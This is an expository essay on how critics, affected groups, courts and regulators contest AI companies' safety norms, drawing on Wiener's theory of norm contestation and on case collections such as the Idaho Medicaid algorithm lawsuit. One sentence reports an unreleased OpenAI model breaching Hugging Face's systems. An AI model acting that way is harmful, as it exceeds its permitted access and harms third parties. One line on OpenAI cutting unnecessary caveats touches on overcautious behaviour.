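# How outside critics and affected groups contest the safety norms of AI developers

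## What developers' safety norms are and who challenges them

Companies that build large AI models write most of the rules for those models. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) publish lists of forbidden uses and largely decide for themselves when a new model is safe enough to release. California, the European Union and other places have begun to regulate this area, but their laws have not replaced the companies' own rules.

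A norm is a shared expectation about how an actor ought to behave, whether or not it is law. A developer safety norm is a rule or practice by which an AI company says what its systems may do, or when they are safe enough to train or release. The company writes its policies and can amend them on its own authority, but customers, regulators and parents come to rely on them and may hold the company to an earlier version. Contestation means challenging a norm, its meaning or how an actor carries it out. Some challengers only object to a rule, while others try to write a better one. In both cases, it matters who may change the rule and how quickly.

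### The forms a safety norm takes

A usage policy tells customers what they may not do with a product. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has three tiers. The first prohibits all users from, among other things, designing weapons or tracking people without their consent. The second covers high-risk uses, such as giving medical advice or screening job applicants, for which a qualified person must review the output and the individual concerned must know that AI was involved. The third sets guidelines for particular products; for example, consumer chatbots must be identified as chatbots. Anthropic's Safeguards Team watches for violations and can warn users, slow their access or cut it off.

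Anthropic changes this text itself, with a few weeks' notice. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, and ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, had a copy by 21 October. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) gave a month's notice of an earlier revision. Anthropic also reserves the right to sign contracts with certain government customers that tailor the restrictions to their public mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate.

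A second kind of document describes how the model should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which ranks instructions by authority. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that OpenAI writes the document and sets the limits, developers steer their applications within those limits, and users steer within the limits set by OpenAI and developers. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee may comment or propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final text. Outsiders can send feedback, which OpenAI credits with many changes since the first version in 2024, but they do not take part in approving the text.

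OpenAI revises the Spec often. Its *Model Release Notes* record revisions in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Smaller edits can be harder to spot. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found a change to the rule on controlling side effects (unwanted changes a model causes while carrying out a task). The rule had moved from the level that nobody can override in a conversation to one that a user can override by explicit instruction. Mowshowitz disliked the move, though it may alter little in practice.

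Anthropic's counterpart is a document it calls Claude's constitution. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, an essay on an early version, criticized Anthropic for not saying who must approve amendments. Lawfare, a legal and security publication, left open whether outside readers would ever have real authority to amend the constitution.

Frontier safety frameworks tie dangerous capabilities to precautions, focusing on the most capable models and the worst outcomes. Under the thresholds OpenAI set out in April 2025, a model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the company must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm and also needs safeguards during development. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards,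 the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic's scaling policy is a comparable document.

OpenAI has both loosened and tightened its safety framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but that after the April 2025 revision it would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a rewrite to make its safeguards stricter. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses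 Frontier RL Training*, the company had also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and was still holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI had already responded to regulation in May 2026 by publishing its Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document explaining how its practices line up with Californian and European requirements.

Finally, developers make decisions about single models. On 1 September 2026, two weeks after OpenAI had called the evidence preliminary, its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold and would need stronger safeguards for release. OpenAI can also withdraw models quickly. It gave users of GPT-4o fifteen days' notice, from 29 January to 13 February 2026, before removing the model from ChatGPT. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies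 the company's announcements, includes a notice of 23 November 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model in July, would leave ChatGPT on 23 December. Many withdrawals are routine, and OpenAI has cited limited usage for several, but others are plainly about safety. In June 2025 the company withdrew a version of o4-mini within a week because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content.

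### What the companies mean by safety

The companies present all these rules as serving safety, so it matters what they mean by the word. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, examined 75 public documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each company's website for seven keywords, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", took the top 25 results per company, and finished collecting in July 2025. They analyzed the texts using critical discourse analysis, a method for studying how wording establishes who has authority and what counts as normal. Two of the researchers developed the coding scheme, and one applied it to all the documents.

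The paper's main finding is that the companies' documents treat responsibility and accountability differently. The documents refer throughout to responsibility, meaning a duty to prevent future harm, and assign it to the companies themselves, users, governments and civil society. They are vague about accountability, the obligation to explain and justify harm that has already happened. Google, for example, supported responsible governance in general terms but advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law. Anthropic asked that regulation be "as surgical as possible". The companies invited collaboration while keeping the power to set priorities.

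De and colleagues also found that the companies present safety as a process that never ends, in which developers test a model, release it in stages, watch what happens and adjust. OpenAI argued, surely correctly, that no laboratory can predict every use or abuse. But the same argument makes it hard for an injured person to show that the company broke its own rule, since a failure after release can look like one of the lessons the process is meant to produce. OpenAI also wrote that the people its technology affects should have real influence over AI's direction, but in the procedures described above, outsiders mostly just send feedback.

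The study covers only what companies publish, so it cannot show what they do internally. It started from a broad definition of safety, so some of the breadth it found comes from the sample. Its readings of company statements are also interpretations. A sentence about shared responsibility may be a way to shed blame, or it may simply be accurate, because users do misuse these systems. The study's data collection ended before the 2026 revisions.

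Some critics ask whose safety these norms protect. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compared two American government texts. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated safety as protection from harms that arise in ordinary use, including discrimination. SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024, dealt mainly with mass casualties and very large financial damage, so a model could satisfy one text and fail the other. Wang concluded that "safety" is a boundary object, a term loose enough that different groups can cooperate around it without agreeing on what it means. The essay's central example comes from Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, who asked at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain whether it is not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes.

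Someone worried mainly about human extinction can answer that the "whom" is everybody, and Wang concedes that the question may look irrelevant to such a person. But a company has limited staff and time, and that answer does not settle which harms it should work on first.

The evidence that companies neglect more immediate harms is mixed. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, draws on the journalist Karen Hao's reporting to argue that executives stressed catastrophic scenarios and deflected attention from nearer problems such as lost jobs. Yet De and colleagues found that the companies list bias and misinformation alongside bioweapons, and *Brainrot* (2026) found that discrimination and hate speech had been a primary concern of generative AI development from the start. *Brainrot* identifies deskilling and addiction as gaps, but the written rules have begun to change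 there too. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec that discourages emotional reliance on the model. The charge that developers care only about extinction is therefore too broad. It is easier to defend the narrower complaint that companies choose which harms count, and that people who suffer other harms have to argue that those count too.

### The challengers and their methods

Affected groups are the people who bear the consequences of a developer's rule, whether or not they use the product. The woman in Harris's example may never have opened an image generator. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), an article by the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), uses the term "rights-holders" instead and includes workers in data supply chains, end users and the neighbours of data centres. The neighbours are a borderline case under the definition used here, because their quarrel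 is usually over water, electricity and land and seldom over what a model may do. IHRB reports their complaint that companies consult them and then nothing changes, and the same complaint recurs elsewhere. IHRB is an advocate in this dispute, but its test of whether engagement changes outcomes is useful.

Only some challengers belong to an affected group. Users complain and sometimes stop using the product. Injured people and their families seek compensation or changes to the product. Campaigners may speak for others or for the public. Workers object to what AI does to their jobs or to the conditions in which they prepare its data. Regulators can demand documents and impose penalties. Governments also buy AI systems, and as large customers they can press for different terms in ways an individual subscriber cannot.

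This account mostly excludes company employees. At OpenAI, employees can propose changes to the Model Spec, and some approve the changes. Their disagreements are therefore part of making the rules, and the public rarely sees those disagreements. An employee becomes an outside challenger by taking the dispute outside the company, for example by giving evidence to a regulator or joining a public campaign.

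A repertoire is the set of familiar methods challengers choose from: complaints, lawsuits, boycotts, petitions, open letters, street protests, press exposure, independent audits, scorecards, contract negotiations and draft rules. Most of these are much older than AI. The methods available to a challenger depend on its position and money. For example, a family can sue but cannot rewrite a procurement contract, while a defence ministry has little need to petition because it can negotiate its contracts directly.

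Challengers also disagree about whether safety norms should be stricter or looser. Some want stronger protection for teenagers or a halt to the training of more powerful models, while others find the existing limits too tight. Security researchers, whose legitimate work can look like an attack, may apply to Anthropic for adjusted safeguards. In March 2026 OpenAI cut what it called unnecessary dead ends and caveats from ChatGPT's answers and attributed the change to user feedback. At least one government has demanded looser limits on its own use. Pressure can therefore loosen a rule as well as tighten it, and a challenger's success does not necessarily improve safety.

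### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied these disputes using several methods, not all suited to the same questions. Collections of cases can show who complains, about what, and which responses follow. But they include only cases that reached the press or a database, so they are poor guides to how common a grievance is. Studies of users who protest or leave reveal more about their motives, though people who post in public may differ from those who cancel quietly.

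Court and regulatory records are the best material for tracing a rule change to a specific challenge because they contain dates, documents and sometimes admissions, though the reasoning is often hidden in settlements. Campaign reports describe demands and tactics in detail, but campaigners have reason to claim credit for changes, and companies have reason to deny that pressure influenced them.

Outside scoring compares a developer's conduct with its promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies partly on whether they publicly report their safety evaluations. Anyone can check whether a company has published a report, but that doesn't establish whether the evaluations were any good. Experiments in public rule-writing can test whether ordinary people can write usable rules and whether a model trained on those rules behaves differently.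 It is harder to test whether a company will accept such rules when they conflict with its interests. Older global disputes over norms have run long enough for their outcomes to be known, which is true of almost no AI dispute, but the analogy between them may not hold.

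## Objection and norm-building in theory

Most theory about contested norms comes from international relations, where norms are the rules states make for one another, such as the ban on torture. In the 1990s many researchers treated a norm as settled once enough states had adopted it. They studied how norms spread and how to get states to comply, and they saw open disagreement as a sign of failure. Antje Wiener, a political scientist at the University of Hamburg, thought they had neglected to ask why a norm should be considered good merely because many follow it. Wiener (2020), in *The Concept of Norm Contestation*, argued that a norm can be good only if it is contested.

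### How Wiener's theory works

Wiener starts by observing that norms have a dual quality. People make them, and the norms then shape what people do. Suppose a company decides that its chatbot must admit to being a chatbot. Users get used to this, rivals copy it, and soon a chatbot that passes for human looks like a fraud. The rule now guides behaviour, but every argument about it, such as whether it covers a character in a game, also changes what people take it to mean. If these arguments help to make the norm, it matters a good deal who gets to take part in them.

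Wiener (2017), in *Agency of the governed in global international relations*, distinguishes two kinds of contestation. Objection, which she calls reactive contestation, means opposing a norm, its breach or its application without helping to rewrite it. Norm-building, or proactive contestation, means engaging critically with a norm to settle what it should mean or how to carry it out. She considers norm-building the rarer of the two.

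Wiener (2017), in *A Theory of Contestation*, a summary of her 2014 book, lists four modes of contestation and the places where each usually dominates: arbitration in courts, deliberation in international organisations, contention in protest movements and justification among experts. The setting of a dispute does not determine whether it is an objection or an attempt to build a norm, and a lawsuit, for instance, can be both. Wiener (2018), in *A Voice through the Practice*, discusses the complaint that a German human rights lawyer brought on behalf of four Iraqis over American breaches of the torture ban, known as the Rumsfeld case after the US defence secretary. The court never took it up, but the network of lawyers behind it put universal jurisdiction (the idea that any country's courts may try certain grave crimes) on the agenda and established the habit of documenting abuses in detail.

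In all three disputes that Wiener followed in that book, objection came before norm-building. The sequence is plausible, but she chose disputes that had a landmark moment and worked from existing literature and documents. That method would make it hard to find disputes that never got beyond objection.

Norms also differ in how general they are, and Wiener sorts them into three levels. The climate and fisheries examples below are hers; the AI column gives rough counterparts.

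| Level | Climate | Fisheries | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental norms | Sustainability | Sustainable fisheries | Chatbots should not harm children |
| Organising principles | Common but differentiated responsibility | Precautionary principle | Riskier uses need stricter safeguards |
| Standards | Emission standards | Quotas, mesh sizes | A consumer chatbot must be identified as a chatbot |

Governments usually negotiate the fundamental norms, which have the widest moral reach and the least detail. Organising principles develop through repeated bargaining among the parties involved. One example is common but differentiated responsibility, under which all countries must protect the climate but some must do more than others. Standards include nearly all the detail people need to follow them. A fisher can choose a net by knowing the permitted mesh size, but not from a general duty to fish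 sustainably.

Wiener expects most argument over fundamental norms, because each step towards putting one into practice raises a new disagreement. Standards leave less to discuss, and people who dislike one tend to reject it through their actions, as they do when they jaywalk or overfish. This fits poorly with her definition of contestation, which ties it to speech. A user who silently cancels a subscription has rejected something, but the theory does not fully settle whether that counts as contestation.

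Each level has three stages. At the constituting stage, negotiators draw up the norm. At the referring stage, the people it will affect relate it to their own situation and, ideally, negotiate its meaning before anyone decides how to implement it. At the implementing stage, people put it into practice locally. The three levels and three stages together give nine sites where a researcher can look for a dispute and ask who is taking part. Wiener is most interested in the middle site, the referring stage for organising principles, because she thinks it offers the best chance of giving affected people a regular role.

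What people can do at a site depends on which practices of validation, or ways of judging a norm and making claims about it, are open to them. Formal validation happens when people with official authority negotiate treaties and similar documents. Social recognition comes from belonging to a group whose members have dealt with one another long enough to take certain norms for granted. Cultural validation draws on a person's own background and experience, so it is open to everyone. In Wiener's fishing example, a government delegate at treaty talks may be able to use all three. By the time the quota reaches a fisher, he can approve or disapprove of it and follow or break it, but he can no longer negotiate it.

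To justify giving affected people a say in norms, Wiener appeals to an old legal maxim, *quod omnes tangit*, which holds that what affects all must be approved by all. Taken literally, the maxim would give every affected person a veto, and nobody could list everyone who is affected. A companion chatbot, for example, affects its users' parents and partners as well as the users themselves. Wiener accepts that the principle will always remain an ideal in world politics. In practice she uses the weaker test of access, which asks whether those affected by a norm have a regular way to take part in making, interpreting or changing it. The more access they have, the more legitimate she considers the order that governs them.

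Access comes in degrees, and it has to be regular, so a single consultation held after a scandal would count for little. Access may also have a practical benefit. Wiener cites research on development policy by Park and Vetterlein, who found that people consider a norm more appropriate the more it belongs to them.

### Tully's two forms of unfreedom

Wiener built much of this on the work of James Tully, a political philosopher at the University of Victoria in Canada. *The Unfreedom of the Moderns in Comparison to their Ideals of Constitutionalism* (Tully, 2000) begins with two principles of legitimacy, the rule of law and popular sovereignty. The 2002 version, which Wiener quotes, describes two forms of unfreedom.

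Tully distinguished exclusion from assimilation. Following the American philosopher John Dewey, he held that the most prominent form of exclusion is the lack of a democratic say for people who are subject to corporations. Under assimilation, people may deliberate, and the authorities may even encourage them to, but only on certain topics, in certain forums and by certain methods of discussion. Their agreements and disagreements then reinforce the status quo.

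Excluded people can do little more than object, while those who help build norms risk assimilation. Assimilation may be the more relevant danger for AI, because developers do ask for comments. If a company asks the public how its chatbot should discuss abortion, but never whether to release the chatbot, participants may improve the answers without influencing the decision that some of them care about most. A limited consultation isn't necessarily a sham, since any workable discussion needs an agenda, but Tully's argument gives a reason to ask whether participants can change that agenda.

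### Disputes over application and over validity

Objection and norm-building describe what a challenger does. A separate distinction concerns what the dispute is about. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, wanted to know when contestation strengthens a norm and when it weakens it, and found that neither Wiener's school nor the older one had an answer. They argued that it depends on the type of dispute. In a dispute over application, the parties accept the norm and disagree about whether it covers a case and what it requires there. In a dispute over validity, they disagree about whether the norm deserves to be followed at all. (Validity in this sense is not Wiener's "validation": delegates engaged in formal validation may be arguing about either.)

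Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that a norm binds mainly because the people it addresses share the belief that it does, and only secondarily because it is enforced. A single breach therefore need not weaken it. If a government tortures prisoners and claims a special exception, and other governments condemn it, all of them have confirmed that torture is normally forbidden. Disputes over how to apply a norm are usually harmless too, because no drafter can foresee every case and arguing over a new one tends to make the norm more precise.

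A dispute over validity challenges the shared belief that the norm is binding. As more people doubt that they are under any obligation, more of them break the norm and fewer others protest, until a breach no longer counts as a breach. On this account, a norm is robust when people mostly obey it and still treat violations as violations.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expected more disputes over application when a norm is vague, or when it tells people to do something rather than refrain from something. By that reasoning, "protect young users" should cause more argument than "do not sell their data". They also gave two reasons why some disputes over application turn into disputes over validity. The norm's promoters may press it so aggressively that their targets feel unfairly treated, or there may be no institution that can settle what the norm requires.

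The evidence for these claims is weaker than the reasoning. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann illustrated their argument with two cases, the whaling ban and the international responsibility to protect populations from atrocities. They saw the validity of the whaling ban under serious attack, but even there violations had not risen dramatically, so the last step of their argument, from doubt about a norm to widespread disobedience, was still a prediction.

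*Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms* (2022), an essay on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, offers a partial counterargument. Governments that reject a norm almost always explain why, and their explanations make its meaning clearer, so even outright rejection can help stabilise it. This seems right about a norm's meaning but is less reassuring about its robustness, because fewer and fewer people may follow a rule even when everyone agrees on exactly what it requires.

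### One rule, four disputes

The essay in Duck of Minerva also pairs norm-building with disputes over application, and objection with disputes over validity. The pairing makes sense because people who reject a rule outright often have little interest in helping to write it. But critics can also help build norms while disputing a rule's validity, or object while disputing only its application. Suppose, for example, that a company's rule allows its chatbot to offer companionship to adults but not to minors.

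A father discovers that his fifteen-year-old son has spent weeks confiding in a chatbot character that calls itself his girlfriend. He complains to the company and then to a newspaper. He agrees with the rule against offering romantic chatbots to minors and wants the company to obey it, so the dispute is over application. The company may reply that the boy gave a false date of birth and that it never knowingly offered him such a chatbot. They then disagree about whether the rule only requires the company to turn away users it knows are minors, or also requires it to find out which users are minors.

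Some parents and child psychologists take up that question with the company. They propose how sure the company must be of a user's age and what the chatbot should do when it is unsure. They also want to settle whether a homework tutor that remembers a child's bad day already counts as a companion. Like the father, they accept the rule, but they are engaged in norm-building.

Objections to the rule's validity can come from opposite directions. A seventeen-year-old might cancel her subscription and tell her followers that no company has the right to decide who may have a companion. A campaigner might call for a boycott, arguing that nobody of any age should be sold imitation friendship. Neither suggests how to improve the rule, and a concession to one would anger the other.

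The usual pairing overlooks norm-building in disputes over validity, meaning whether a rule deserves to be followed. A youth organisation, for example, argues that age is the wrong test for access to a chatbot's companionship features, because some adults are far more vulnerable than many sixteen-year-olds. It contests the existing rule by drafting a replacement, under which anyone may use the features up to a daily limit and the chatbot withdraws them from users who show signs of dependence.

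Real disputes fall into this last category too. Governments that reject the whaling ban have worked to change it from inside the commission that runs it. In the torture case, Wiener found that American officials used their formal authority to reduce the ban to a narrow standard about interrogation techniques. She cites Schmidt and Sikkink, who concluded that the Bush administration sometimes appeared to argue about application when it was really attacking validity. Similarly, a company could keep forbidding companionship for minors while redefining "companionship" until hardly anything qualified.

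Neither distinction is easy to apply. Wiener herself describes the American officials' conduct as reactive contestation in one sentence and as proactive in the next. Whether an objection concerns application or validity also depends on which norm is being considered. The youth organisation rejects the age rule, but it accepts the norm "do not exploit vulnerable users" and disagrees only about how to apply it. Wiener's levels help here, because an attack on a standard may leave the underlying fundamental norm intact or even reinforce it. Anyone who describes a dispute as one over validity should therefore specify the level of the norm in dispute.

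Wolff and Zimmermann (2016), in *Between Banyans and battle scenes*, described contestation along three separate dimensions. Intensity ranges from questioning how a norm applies to disputing whether it is valid, depth from technical norms to the foundations of the whole order, and form from conventional methods to disruptive ones. They wrote that any combination is possible in principle.

### The critics and Wiener's replies

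Wolff and Zimmermann made a more basic complaint after examining the work of four scholars, including Wiener. They found that all four treat contestation as good but neither define nor justify its limits. Wiener values contestation because it lets people from different backgrounds work out what they mean and so reach a more legitimate order. She warns that too much of it, or contestation at the wrong level, can create dangerous conflict, but she does not say how much is too much. Her remedy is inclusive dialogue, which some challengers do not want. For instance, talks with the company are no use to the campaigner in the example, who wants the product gone.

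Wolff and Zimmermann did not define the limits of legitimate contestation because they thought any authoritative limit would be arbitrary and repressive. They proposed describing all forms of contestation before judging any of them.

In *A Reply to My Critics*, Wiener (2017) answered a different group, the contributors to a symposium in *Polity*. She acknowledged that contestation may lead to conflict or consent, and explained that she wants wider access partly to reduce conflict. Her later account of the torture ban supports the critics more than this reply does. Some of the norm-builders in that case were officials trying to weaken a protection, and they could do so because they had the best access of anyone. If norm-building can do harm, more of it does not show that a norm is improving.

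Havercroft and Duvall (2017), in *Challenges of an agonistic constructivism for international relations*, asked whether the theory confines contestation to the referring stage. Sundaram (2016), in *Norm Contestation and Global Governance*, shared their worry and added that Wiener's three levels form a hidden hierarchy, with stable fundamental norms at the top, plain instructions at the bottom and all the change in between. Yet arguments at the middle level can change the norms above and below it. When Brazil under President Lula joined the intervention in Haiti, its government reinterpreted the fundamental norm of non-intervention, insisting that non-intervention did not mean indifference.

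Wiener answered "of course no" to the question about stages. She had concentrated on the middle level because she expected the most likely openings for policy change there. She added that norms can also move between levels, as in the "Turbot War" of 1995, a fishing dispute in which Canada and the European Union used guns as well as diplomacy. The permitted catch had been a fixed standard, but it became an organising principle after the dispute, when the parties could negotiate their percentages of it. Wiener conceded that she should not have restricted her levels to institutions of government and ought to include layers of society. Including them is useful for AI, because schoolchildren may have firm ideas about deepfakes of classmates long before any company writes a rule.

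Sundaram also found that Wiener calls for a "multilogue" among many different participants but doesn't fully explain how they would ask one another for reasons, or get from those reasons to a decision. Without such an explanation, a company could invite ten thousand comments and never say why it rejected any of them, yet access would look excellent if measured only by the number of participants.

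The remaining criticism is that the theory neglects power. Wolff and Zimmermann wrote that anyone who studies challengers must also study the system of rule they face, including where its norms came from and who enforces them. Wiener argued that her model already includes power in the form of unequal access. Only actors with access to all three practices of validation can fully contest norms, and in treaty politics these are the governments that lawyers call the "masters of the treaty". Most other people have access to only one or two.

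This answer is reasonable but incomplete, and it gives researchers something they can check. But access and influence do not always go together. Someone may attend every meeting and lose every time because another person makes the final decision. The lawyers in the torture case had no formal validation and still changed the debate. A large customer with no formal role in a company's rule-making may also get its way by threatening to leave.

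### When the rule-maker is a company

Wiener's scheme places firms at the bottom, as followers that implement standards others have set. AI developers, however, write the standards they implement. They also choose the principles behind those standards (which uses are high-risk, for example) and interpret the fundamental norm of safety. Except where the law intervenes, one organisation can occupy all nine sites in the scheme at once.

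States need one another's consent to make or change a treaty, but an AI company can change its usage policy on its own. A fisher whose quota is set by treaty at least has a government that took part in the talks, and he may be able to vote it out. Chatbot users have no representative at the company, and people who never signed up have even less of a connection to it.

Companies answer to courts and legislatures in a way that states generally do not. A parliament can replace a developer's rule with a law, and affected people who are citizens will have had some part in choosing that parliament. Challengers may therefore gain a say over a norm without access to the company, which a researcher who looked only at the company's own procedures would miss.

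One could also deny that a company owes anybody access. A restaurant changes its menu without asking everyone who eats there, and dissatisfied customers go elsewhere. Tully would presumably reply that people subject to a corporation lack a democratic say however well it treats them. But people are not equally subject to every rule, and the case for access is strongest where they cannot escape a rule's consequences by leaving. The restaurant comparison works reasonably well for a rule about a chatbot's tone, because users who dislike it can switch. It fails for the woman in Kamala Harris's example, whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfakes, because she may not be a customer of the company and so may have no business to take elsewhere.

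Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's account of how norms weaken needs more adjustment. It assumes a community whose members sustain a norm by believing in it and condemning those who break it. A company can impose a rule on its users through software, whatever they believe. If most teenagers came to despise the ban on companionship, the chatbot could still refuse them, and they would respond by giving false birth dates or moving to rival products. A company can also drop a rule that nearly everybody supports. The robustness of a developer's safety norm therefore depends first on what the company wants, or on what others can make it want. Shared belief still matters because it determines whether outsiders treat a broken promise as a breach and penalize the company for it.

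Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's warning about missing institutions applies to AI developers with little change. A company that writes a rule usually also judges complaints about it, so the father in the example has no neutral body to turn to unless a court or regulator takes his case. If Deitelhoff and Zimmermann are right, this can lead people who began by asking a company to obey its own rule to deny that the company should be making the rule at all.

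## Collections of cases: who challenges AI systems, and what happens next

In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) collected 43 disputes in which people affected by an AI system, or groups acting for them, made specific demands of whoever built, used or oversaw it. They examined what these people and groups did and what resulted.

The paper borrows its model of accountability from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. In this model, an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can question it, judge it and impose consequences, as when a minister answers to parliament. Pi and colleagues treat the challengers as the forum and the institution as the actor, which overstates the challengers' power. A disabled man who loses hours of home care can ask questions and reach his own verdict, but he cannot punish a state government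 without the help of a court, a regulator or widespread bad publicity.

### How researchers built the collections

Pi and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public archive of press reports about AI failures, for words such as "protest", "petition", "lawsuit" and "strike". The search returned 296 results. They then added cases from the news and from two earlier academic collections, and had 87 candidates after removing duplicates. They kept a case only if identifiable challengers had taken concrete action against an identifiable opponent, and they stopped adding cases once new ones no longer produced new categories.

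One researcher coded all 43 cases, and two others each independently recoded half of them. The coders disagreed on 12 cases, mostly because the second coder had found rulings or news reports that the first had missed, and rarely over what a category meant. They resolved these disagreements by discussion. The result for a given case can therefore depend on which documents a coder finds.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 systems that critics wanted scrapped. Owners had abandoned 24 of them, though the paper counts a system as abandoned if even one place had dropped it. It describes six phases that such campaigns tend to go through, often out of order: critics discover the system or its harm, investigate it, spread the word and argue with the owner, who then decides what to do and, if the critics win, winds the system down. Most owners who abandoned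 a system did so by choice. When a court or regulator forced them to, it usually took years.

Most owners who abandoned a system did not reopen decisions it had already made, and few paid compensation. A system that one owner abandoned could also stay in use elsewhere. When the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol's software for predicting where crime would occur, the company changed its name to Geolitica a month later and kept contracts with dozens of other cities.

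*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines who answers for a harm once it is public. It analyses all 962 incidents then in the database and looks closely at the 48 that editors had tagged as having a response. The tag does not mean that a system was abandoned. Only 5 of the 163 tagged reports met the database's own definition of an official response. The others recorded companies' remarks to journalists or regulators, or the reactions of parents, victims and lawmakers.

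Richards and colleagues also found that knowing whom to blame did not make a response more likely. Incidents in which one organisation had both developed and deployed the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with responses. Incidents in which neither the developer nor the deployer was known made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with responses. Most of these incidents involved deepfakes, and the responses the editors had tagged were largely public outcry. The comparison is good evidence that identifiable companies often don't respond, but it doesn't show that anonymity leads to accountability.

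The three collections overlap a good deal. All three draw on the same incident database, and Pi and colleagues cite Johnson and colleagues as a source for 14 of their 43 cases. Where the papers' findings agree, those findings are partly based on the same events.

### Challengers, targets and responses

Pi and colleagues sort challengers into four kinds: affected individuals, public-interest groups, collectives of workers or professionals, and regulators. Of their 43 cases, 37 involve more than one kind. Individuals are usually the ones with an injury and legal standing, while organisations provide money, expertise and publicity. Regulators fit awkwardly because the paper otherwise describes contestation as pressure "from below". Pi and colleagues argue that a regulator can also act from below when the law is unclear or a company is beyond its reach.

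The paper lists five things that people challenge. The narrowest is a system's output, such as a chatbot's wrong answer or a false match in a police search. People also challenge a system's design, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where an algorithm treated dual nationality as a sign of possible fraud. Some object to any use of AI for a given purpose, however well it works, and these cases are closest to disputes over validity. Others object to the institution's conduct, such as its failure to consult anyone, and others object to physical infrastructure such as data centres. A dispute often begins with one bad output and then widens.

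Institutions mostly resist. The paper identifies six kinds of response, and most cases show more than one.

| Response | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity | A tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the customer |
| Denying or playing down harm | Cruise at first left out of its account to regulators that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian | California suspended its permit |
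| Restricting who may complain, or where | Clearview AI argued that an Illinois privacy law did not cover a New York company | A court rejected the argument |
| Justifying the system | Arkansas called its home-care algorithm "much more objective" than human assessors | The state replaced it after losing in court |
| Avoiding scrutiny | Houston's schools withheld a teacher-scoring formula as a trade secret | The district agreed not to fire teachers over scores they could not challenge |
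| Conceding a little, or delaying | Amazon appealed a French fine for intrusive monitoring of workers | The monitoring continued during the appeal |

Most of these defences failed in the end, but that is weak evidence of how well they usually work. The database was built from newspapers, and a company that successfully denies a harm may never appear in them. Even a failed defence takes up the challenger's time, which is hardest on people with little money.

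### Fourteen years in Idaho

The longest dispute in the collection, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, concerns Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In Idaho, Medicaid pays for support that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in an institution. In 2011 the state used a new calculation tool that cut many of these adults' budgets. Twelve residents sued, according to the Associated Press (2016). Lawyers from the Idaho branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed the case in January 2012. The ACLU of Idaho reports that the state claimed its formula was a trade secret but had to disclose it early in the case.

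In 2014 a federal court let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the programme and halted the cuts. This restored about $16 million in assistance, according to the estimate in ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults* (2014). Two years later the judge, B. Lynn Winmill, ruled that the tool was so unreliable and arbitrary that it violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure when a government takes something away. The state settled and promised a new tool, with the goal of finishing it in two years. Johnson and colleagues report that reaching the settlement took 2,000 hours of lawyers' time and more than $40,000 in expert fees.

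By spring 2026 the state still had no new tool. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) explains the delay. A working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers compared three assessments, and the state chose the SIS-A. The state missed the original target and then the court's June 2022 deadline. It had accepted federal pandemic money and said the conditions required it to run the old and new assessments side by side. It decided to wait until the conditions expired, without asking the court for more time.

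Meanwhile, the plaintiffs had asked to see the SIS-A's manual, and its publisher refused. The court ruled in 2023 that people must be able to see the manual in some circumstances. The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to start again. In March 2025 Winmill held the health department in contempt, though he called whether it had substantially complied "a close call". He ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for one year of monitoring but refused to impose broader changes. He wrote that thirteen years on the case had taught him that federal courts "aren't at their best" when supervising agreements to reform whole departments.

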